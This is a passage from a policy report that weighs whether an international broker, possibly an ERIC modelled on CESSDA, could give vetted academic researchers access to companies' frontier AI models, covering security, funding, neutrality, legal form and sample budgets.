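A broker would also have more bargaining power than a small university team negotiating alone. METR obtained good publication rights when Anthropic had publicly promised independent scrutiny and the press was reporting on the talks. A small team could not expect the same, but a broker could obtain similar terms for everyone it approved. It could also publish a list of who received access and who did not. Even evaluators can be reluctant to discuss their access. In the replies to the forum post, one commenter thought it reasonable for METR to keep special access quiet so that other groups would not pester the companies for the same, while others thought this self-defeating.

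*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) adds that with independent experts, society would not have to rely entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. The paper argues for auditors who check a company's safety claims, a narrower job than a broker's, but the same reasoning applies to a broker. A broker would also widen the range of questions studied. Government institutes concentrate on severe dangers and would probably not pay much attention to how well models answer medical questions in Slovenian.

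### The case against

Security is the most serious objection to a broker, because connections to several frontier models would make it a very attractive target for spies and thieves. Hurel and colleagues found that stolen passwords, and access that lasts longer than it should, increase the danger at every level of access. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Reuters reported that the companies have discussed banning embedded evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, and a broker would serve all of them by design. The broker could reduce the risk by never holding weights, assigning separate staff to each company and starting with the lower levels of access. Security concerns may still rule out full inspection of the newest models for now.

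Cost is an obstacle, but probably a smaller one. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. A broker would need much less, because the researchers would do the research themselves. It would still need security staff, lawyers, technical reviewers and computing, and there is no settled system for funding even existing evaluators.

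A formally independent broker could also come under the control of the companies or governments it depends on. If companies can withdraw access whenever they like, its staff may avoid approving projects that would annoy them, even without a threat. Governments that fund the broker might want it to favour their own universities, keep out researchers from rival countries or concentrate on military questions. Mixed funding would reduce the pressure from funders, but few companies have frontier models, and losing access to one company's models would be a serious blow. Only a long contract or a legal duty to give access would remove the pressure from companies.

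The last objection is that a broker would duplicate existing work. Government institutes already have relationships with developers, and METR is inside Anthropic. The leading companies also have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit with an AI Safety Fund for independent research, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) presents as an existing intermediary. A new body would compete with all of them for the same few experts. This is a good reason not to build another organisation that tests unreleased models for dangerous abilities, but a weaker argument against helping academics with their own questions, because the institutes were not set up to do that and the forum belongs to the companies.

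### What the broker would need

1. **A source of access.** Developers would have to commit themselves for several years to admitting researchers whom the broker approves, at named levels of access. They could object on limited grounds such as security, but somebody else would decide. Without a contract or a law of this kind, the broker could only pass on requests.
2. **Security.** The broker should leave the weights with the developer, record what researchers do, end access automatically and keep each company's information separate. It would need stricter rules for fine-tuning and inspection than for extra queries.
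3. **Speed.** Approval should take weeks, because developers may replace a model within months. For tests before release, the broker would have to vet researchers in advance, so that they could use their 20 business days for research.
4. **Neutrality.** Neither developers nor funders should choose the researchers or control their conclusions. The broker should publish its decisions, including refusals, and allow appeals. Nobody should vote on a project that concerns their own employer.
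5. **Money and computing.** The broker would need funding for several years from more than one source, as well as computing for researchers who cannot pay. Developers could supply some of it at cost, but a broker that relied on their free credits would be easier to influence.
6. **Legal protection.** Developers should promise in writing not to sue or suspend researchers who follow the rules. The broker should have money for legal defence, since other people could still sue.
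7. **Reach across jurisdictions.** The rules must hold when the developer is in California, the researcher in Slovenia and the server in a third country. Courts in each place would have to recognise the broker's contracts, and governments would have to let foreign researchers take part. One reply to the forum post suggested that outsiders may now need US government approval to use an unreleased American model. If so, a broker could have every company's consent and still be unable to admit the team from Ljubljana.

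## Could an ERIC host an international access broker?

Governments, research organisations and think tanks have proposed many shared public bodies for AI, but none seems to have recommended an ERIC that would arrange access to companies' models. Most of the proposals are about building or controlling AI, and few concern outside researchers who want to study a model someone else owns. The arguments for and against an ERIC as access broker therefore have to come from the ERIC regulation and CESSDA's record.

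### Who has proposed a shared body

Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) have come closest to considering an ERIC as host for an access broker. Their *Building CERN for AI* is a plan for a European laboratory that would build trustworthy general-purpose AI. They estimated that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, asked the non-profit The Good Lobby to compare six legal models: CERN, Euratom, the European Research Council, EuroHPC, the ERIC and Imec, a national non-profit research institute. The Good Lobby preferred a joint undertaking like EuroHPC.

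Petropoulos and colleagues explain why a treaty would take too long and why the European Research Council's structure would not work, but they give no reason for rejecting the ERIC. They probably rejected it because an ERIC may carry out only limited economic activity, and they wanted a laboratory that could develop commercial applications and share the revenue among public and private contributors. An access broker would not need to do either, so their choice is weak evidence about which legal form would suit a broker.

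Few other European proposals discuss legal form. *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2024) compared six of them and suggested a joint undertaking, an EU "mission" or "flagship" programme, or a new body. One of the six, from the Scientific Advice Mechanism (2024), which advises the Commission, was for a publicly funded institute, spread across several countries, that would give scientists computing and training. A Commission official told Science|Business that ELIXIR, which links life science databases across Europe, could be a model. ELIXIR is not an ERIC, but like CESSDA it has a small hub and national centres.

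Some researchers want an autonomous body founded by states instead of a network. Hoos and Irgens say in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the EU's initiatives fall far short of a real "CERN for AI", which they understand as such a body. In EMBL's *A European strategy for AI in science* (2025), Europe's intergovernmental research organisations offered their own governance models as a foundation.

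The EU has started RAISE, a "virtual institute" for AI in science. In *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, the European Commission promised €600 million for computing time in AI gigafactories, the large computing centres that the EU is planning. RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argued in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* that RAISE should be independent, perhaps as a joint undertaking, and should have its own research teams and agenda, unlike ordinary research infrastructures. At least one ERIC is already involved. Euro-BioImaging (2026) reported that it belongs to a consortium that the Commission has invited to prepare a grant for coordinating AI-enabled science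 under RAISE. RAISE offers computing, data and training, but does not promise access to companies' closed models.

Proposals for worldwide bodies mostly concern safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars have drawn on the International Atomic Energy Agency, CERN, and the UN's civil aviation body and climate panel, and that many think copying any single institution would be a mistake. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes several draft treaties, including one for an organisation that would monitor AI, enforce limits and do research. It also records the view that no such treaty is feasible in the short to medium term. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) compares with fourteen other institutions and instruments and treats as a possible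 basis for a second centre of AI governance.

One of these plans includes model access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States, its allies and companies form a partnership to train a frontier model and let users in member countries query it. The partnership would control the model it shared, whereas a broker would have to obtain access from others.

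### Would a broker count as a research infrastructure?

Article 2 of the ERIC regulation defines research infrastructure broadly, with a catch-all for any other unique entity that is essential to excellent research. A service that lets researchers study frontier models could fit that wording. But under Article 3, an ERIC's main task is to "establish and operate" the infrastructure, and an office that only forwarded applications to companies would operate nothing that researchers use.

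The founders could solve this by having the broker run something itself, such as a secure system for remote sessions, a shared collection of tests, or computing for open models. They could then describe the secure system as the infrastructure and the models as the objects that researchers study with it, just as an observatory is infrastructure for studying stars it does not own. However, a model provider could end access by cancelling its contract.

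CESSDA is a partial precedent. Its hub holds no data, and the Commission still accepted it as a research infrastructure, but that infrastructure includes the national archives, which the members designate and fund. The broker's most valuable resources would belong to companies outside the consortium. The Commission's experts would probably ask for proof that those companies had agreed to take part, so the founders would need signed contracts, or at least firm written commitments, before they applied.

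### Could it stay non-economic and open?

Vetting academic researchers and giving them free access is a non-economic activity on any normal reading. Selling services is riskier, because a broker that developers paid to evaluate their products would compete with auditors and consulting firms. An ERIC could do a little of this at market prices with separate accounts, but the income would make it dependent on the companies it dealt with. Paying developers for the use of their models should not be a problem, because EU competition law is mainly concerned with what a body sells. The simplest rule would be to charge neither researchers nor developers and to rely on members' contributions and grants for funding.

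The duty to give European researchers "effective access" is harder to satisfy. The access rules in the statutes can be selective, since any scarce facility turns people away, but the ERIC has to apply them itself. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside access to frontier systems still depends in practice on the developer's discretion. If a company could refuse any application from Ljubljana without giving a reason, the ERIC could not provide the access its statutes require. The same would be true if the US government stopped foreigners from using unreleased American models.

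The requirement would still apply after the ERIC was founded. If several developers withdrew, the ERIC would have to tell the Commission that its main task was in serious danger. It could probably survive by supporting work on open models, which is another reason to give the broker its own secure system and computing from the start.

The Commission's control over the statutes would also protect researchers. The principles on user access are an essential element of the statutes, so the members would need a new Commission decision to narrow them, for example to projects on military risks.

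### The form tested against the broker's needs

| What the broker needs | What an ERIC supplies | What an ERIC lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A source of access | Legal capacity to sign contracts with developers | Power to make a developer sign one |
| Security | Its own purchasing rules, and the freedom to set one standard for every site | Immunity from searches and lawsuits; power to clear its own staff for secret work |
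| Speed | A director who can approve projects between Assembly meetings | A quick foundation |
| Neutrality | An Assembly without companies; an access policy that members cannot change alone | A built-in ban on government instructions to staff |
| Money and computing | Yearly contributions from several countries; tax relief on the hub's purchases | A guarantee that members will stay |
| Legal protection | Limited liability for members and compulsory insurance | Protection for researchers against prosecutors or other claimants |
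| Reach across jurisdictions | Recognition in every EU state and in other member countries | Any special status in the United States, unless it joins |

The ERIC's main strength is that no single government can close it. When the United States refocused its AI institute on national security in 2025, nobody else had a vote. CESSDA's hub has kept working since CESSDA lost Denmark and Serbia as members. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that an ERIC would still exist at the end of a five-year contract.

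Companies cannot be members of an ERIC, which is an advantage if the ERIC decides who may examine their products. Their technical knowledge would still be useful, so the statutes could create an advisory forum for them, like the one CESSDA has for its archives. Each developer could also appoint a liaison officer, a practice that Charnock and colleagues note in other industries. But the statutes bind only members, so the ERIC could bind a developer only by contract, and a company that lost interest could let the contract expire.

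### Could the United States join?

Most frontier developers are American, so an international broker would benefit from US support. But the United States could join only as a third country, with the Assembly's approval, and it would have to accept that the EU's Court of Justice decides disputes among members. It would also be awkward for the United States to provide the equivalent tax treatment that an ERIC requires of non-EU members, because it has no VAT and the states levy its sales taxes.

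EU and associated countries would keep the majority of votes however much the United States paid. It would be hard to persuade Congress to fund a body on these terms.

An ERIC's voting rules could accommodate a membership that is mostly from outside the EU. Under the European Social Survey ERIC's *Statutes* (2024), if EU states make up less than half of the members, they share 51 per cent of the votes equally and the other members share the rest. With eight EU states and twelve other countries, each EU state would have 6.4 per cent of the votes and each of the others 4.1 per cent. A broker could therefore have members around the world, but they would have to accept that EU states would always hold a majority of the votes.

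Some non-European countries would be in a better position than the United States. Canada, which Petropoulos and colleagues name as a trusted partner in Horizon Europe, would probably qualify as an associated country. It would then count towards the majority and could host the seat.

US membership is desirable but not essential. American companies could sign contracts with the ERIC, and American researchers could apply for access if the statutes allowed it. The ERIC could also make an agreement with the US government's AI institute. US government permission for foreign researchers to use the most capable models would matter much more than a US membership fee.

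### Two designs with assumed numbers

A broker could copy CESSDA, with a small hub and an access centre in each country, or it could run a single secure site. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show how the designs differ, not figures from published budgets. Both designs have the same twelve members: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Sweden, Ireland, Slovenia, Estonia, the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland. Each member has one vote, and a two-thirds majority is eight votes if all twelve vote.

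| Assumption, per year | National access centres | Single secure site |
|---|---|---|
| Central staff | 15, at €120,000 each | 60, at €150,000 each |
| Staff in national centres | 5 per country, at €100,000 each | None |
| Premises and systems | €0.7 million for the hub and €0.2 million per centre | €4 million |
| Use of developers' models | €4 million | €4 million |
| The ERIC's own computing | None | €11 million for 500 rented AI chips |
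| Legal costs and insurance | €0.5 million | €2 million |
| Shared budget | €7 million | €30 million |
| Extra spending by the countries | €8.4 million | None |
| Projects | 200 | 60 |
| Total cost per project | €77,000 | €500,000 |

The computing figure assumes that the chips run all year at €2.50 an hour each. In the network, 150 projects need only extra queries, at €10,000 each, and 50 need fine-tuning or a partial view of the model's internals, at €50,000 each. The site would take fewer projects but could offer deeper inspection, and it would use its own chips for open models.

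If the network's members paid for the hub in proportion to GDP, Germany would pay about €1.7 million and Slovenia about €26,000. But Slovenia would also have to find €700,000 for its own access centre, nearly three times the budget its data archive reported in CESSDA's survey. If the Netherlands hosted the single site and paid 30 per cent of the budget, and the others shared the rest in proportion to GDP, Germany would pay about €5.4 million and Slovenia about €84,000, and neither would have its own centre to fund.

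The design with the much larger total budget is therefore far cheaper for Slovenia, and would also be cheaper for Estonia, Ireland, Norway and Sweden. Together, those five countries could block any decision that needs two-thirds of the votes, including one to require a centre in every country. Germany and the other large economies would have the opposite interest.

If the United States joined the network as a thirteenth member on the same terms, it would owe about 60 per cent of the hub's budget, or €4.2 million, and hold one of thirteen votes. A 25 per cent cap, like BBMRI-ERIC's, would reduce its contribution to €1.75 million.

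The single site is better for security, because a developer using the network would have to trust twelve secure rooms and would probably judge all of them by the weakest. Many of CESSDA's archives still lack the equipment for sensitive data, which is not encouraging for a network. But the single site would depend heavily on its host country, and if the Netherlands left, the researchers would have nowhere to work.

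Three or four well-equipped centres serving researchers from all the members would be a reasonable compromise. They would cost less than twelve centres, and the loss of one host would not stop the work.

### One application under each design

The team in Ljubljana needs a partial view of the model's internal calculations. Assume that its university has already signed a standing agreement with the broker. In the network, the application would go like this:

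1. The Slovenian access centre checks the team's identity, funding and computers in one week.
2. The hub sends the proposal to two reviewers from other countries, who have two weeks.
3. The developer has two weeks to object, on grounds listed in its contract, such as a specific security risk. If it does, an independent adjudicator decides.
4. The hub and the developer spend a week setting up the connection.
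5. The team works in the secure room in Ljubljana, on a session that runs on the developer's servers. Staff at the centre check the results before the team takes them out.

The team could start after about six weeks. The Assembly would play no part in that process, which is essential if it meets only every six months, as CESSDA's does. It would adopt the rules, appoint the Director and perhaps hear appeals about procedure.

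At the single site, the review and the developer's two weeks would be the same, but each researcher would also need a background check from their own government. If the check took six weeks and the next free place was a month later, the team would start after about ten weeks and have to live near the site throughout the project. The longer wait makes sense for someone who needs to inspect a whole model, but not for the Slovenian study.

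Both routes would fail if the developer withdrew the model partway through a project. The contract would have to require the developer to keep the approved version available to the team for a fixed period, such as six months from the start of the project, even if the public could no longer use it.

### Where the comparison with archives breaks

An archive holds a copy of each dataset, which the depositor has agreed to share on stated terms, so it still has the data if the depositor loses interest or closes down. A broker would hold no copy of a closed model, and the company could withdraw or replace the model within months.

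Archives also have thousands of depositors, so one researcher's refusal to share a survey makes little difference to the catalogue, whereas a broker would depend on a handful of companies. Funders and journals often require researchers to deposit their data, but nobody requires companies to deposit their models.

Developers can also reach researchers without a broker. Lavinda lists OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program among the existing schemes. A developer that already chooses its own researchers would need a reason to let a public body choose them instead. Doing so might save staff time, since Charnock and colleagues warn that more outside access could strain companies' internal capacity. The developer might also gain public trust. These benefits may persuade a company to admit more researchers, but they are unlikely to persuade it to give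 up its veto.

An archive protects survey respondents, and its staff know how to check whether a table could identify one of them. A broker would have to protect the AI company's secrets and anyone a misused model might harm. Judging whether a description of a model's weakness is safe to publish is much harder than checking whether a table has too few people in one cell.

Cost is another difference. One more download costs an archive almost nothing, whereas every query to a frontier model uses computing that somebody has to pay for, so model use takes up more than half of the hub's budget in the first design.

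Timing is probably the most serious mismatch, because a developer may release several generations of models in the 26 months that CESSDA's application took. Contracts would therefore have to cover whatever models a company offers in a given year rather than particular ones. The broker's founders would also have to build the practices and trust that CESSDA inherited from the old network.

Much of the archives' experience would still be useful. The founders could adapt the secure connection between the UK Data Service and GESIS, including its contract template. Open models are well suited to archiving because their licences usually allow copying. A broker could preserve old versions and their documentation so researchers could repeat experiments years later. This would meet the regulation's definition of an infrastructure more easily than any other part of the broker's work, and no company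 could take the copies away.

### Starting under national law

The slow ERIC procedure need not delay the broker. Following CESSDA's example, the founders could register a company or foundation in one country, hire a small staff, and convert the organisation into an ERIC later.

A temporary body would also let governments find out whether developers will sign acceptable contracts, which is the most important question, before spending years on statutes, tax declarations and parliamentary approval. If no developer signed within a year or two, the governments could stop. If two or three did, the founders could show the Commission that European researchers would get access.

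The broker's founders could avoid the imbalance in CESSDA AS, where one ministry held all the shares, by giving each country an equal share from the beginning or by using an association with one vote per member. They should set a date by which they must either apply for ERIC status or choose another permanent form, because a temporary arrangement that works can easily continue for years. Each contract with a developer should pass automatically to the successor organisation, so that the company can't use the conversion to renegotiate its terms.

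### Supplying the missing power by law

An ERIC, like a company, cannot force a developer to open a model, but the EU could do so by law and leave the ERIC to organise the access. The obvious model is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which covers platform data. A similar rule for AI could let a national authority or the Commission's AI Office order access to a model, while the ERIC vetted applicants and ran the secure sessions. The two roles should stay separate, because an ERIC that had to punish a developer would find it difficult to ask for its technical help.

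A smaller step is possible under existing law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't say what this means in practice. The Commission could accept access through the broker as one way to meet that expectation. Companies that had signed the code would then have a practical reason to sign the broker's contract.

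The twelve member governments in the example all buy AI services, so they could also require suppliers to admit vetted researchers. They will also have some influence over computing. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma*, several EU states and tens of businesses together are set to allocate more than 83 per cent of the computing in the AI gigafactories. The states could make research access a condition for any developer that wants to train a model on their share. This would mostly affect European developers, though, because the leading American companies have plenty of computing elsewhere.

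All these measures have limits. EU law applies most clearly to models that companies offer in the EU, so a company could keep its newest model off the European market or otherwise out of the law's reach. New legislation would take years, and the US government might regard a duty to admit foreign researchers as a security threat. A duty limited to released models and the lower levels of access would have the best chance of succeeding. It would be enough for the team in Ljubljana if it included a partial view of the models' internals, but it would not help anyone who wanted to test a model before release.

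### Choosing another form

A joint undertaking would make sense if the broker also had to buy computing on a very large scale, since the EU could pay a large share of the cost. But if it were set up like EuroHPC, the Commission would have half the votes while also enforcing the AI Act against the developers the broker deals with. It also might not start quickly. Petropoulos and colleagues praise EuroHPC for becoming operational ten months after its proposal, but the Commission was still running it then. They also cite the European Court of Auditors, which found that EuroHPC still had only 36 staff at the end of 2023 and struggled to recruit specialists, some of whom a broker would also want to hire.

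An EDIC would be a poor choice for an international broker, because its rules bar non-EU hosts and leave little room for non-EU members. A treaty organisation would better suit a worldwide membership and very sensitive material, but it would need the most political agreement, and there is little sign of that.

The broker could permanently remain a foundation or company under national law, but its funding would be less secure. An ERIC would be better if the broker's main purpose was to provide a lasting public service to researchers in Europe and a few partner countries, and if the founders had already secured the developers' cooperation.

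The founders could also ask an existing ERIC to host the broker. CESSDA has experience with vetting and secure access, and its archives now have a permanent working group on AI. But brokering access to frontier models for every discipline would go well beyond social science data, so the Assembly would have to change CESSDA's tasks. That would require two-thirds of the votes and a new Commission decision, and the archives would have to share the Director's time with a service most did not ask for. A pilot limited to social scientists would be easier to justify. CESSDA could begin with open models, which the archives could preserve and document much as they do their data.
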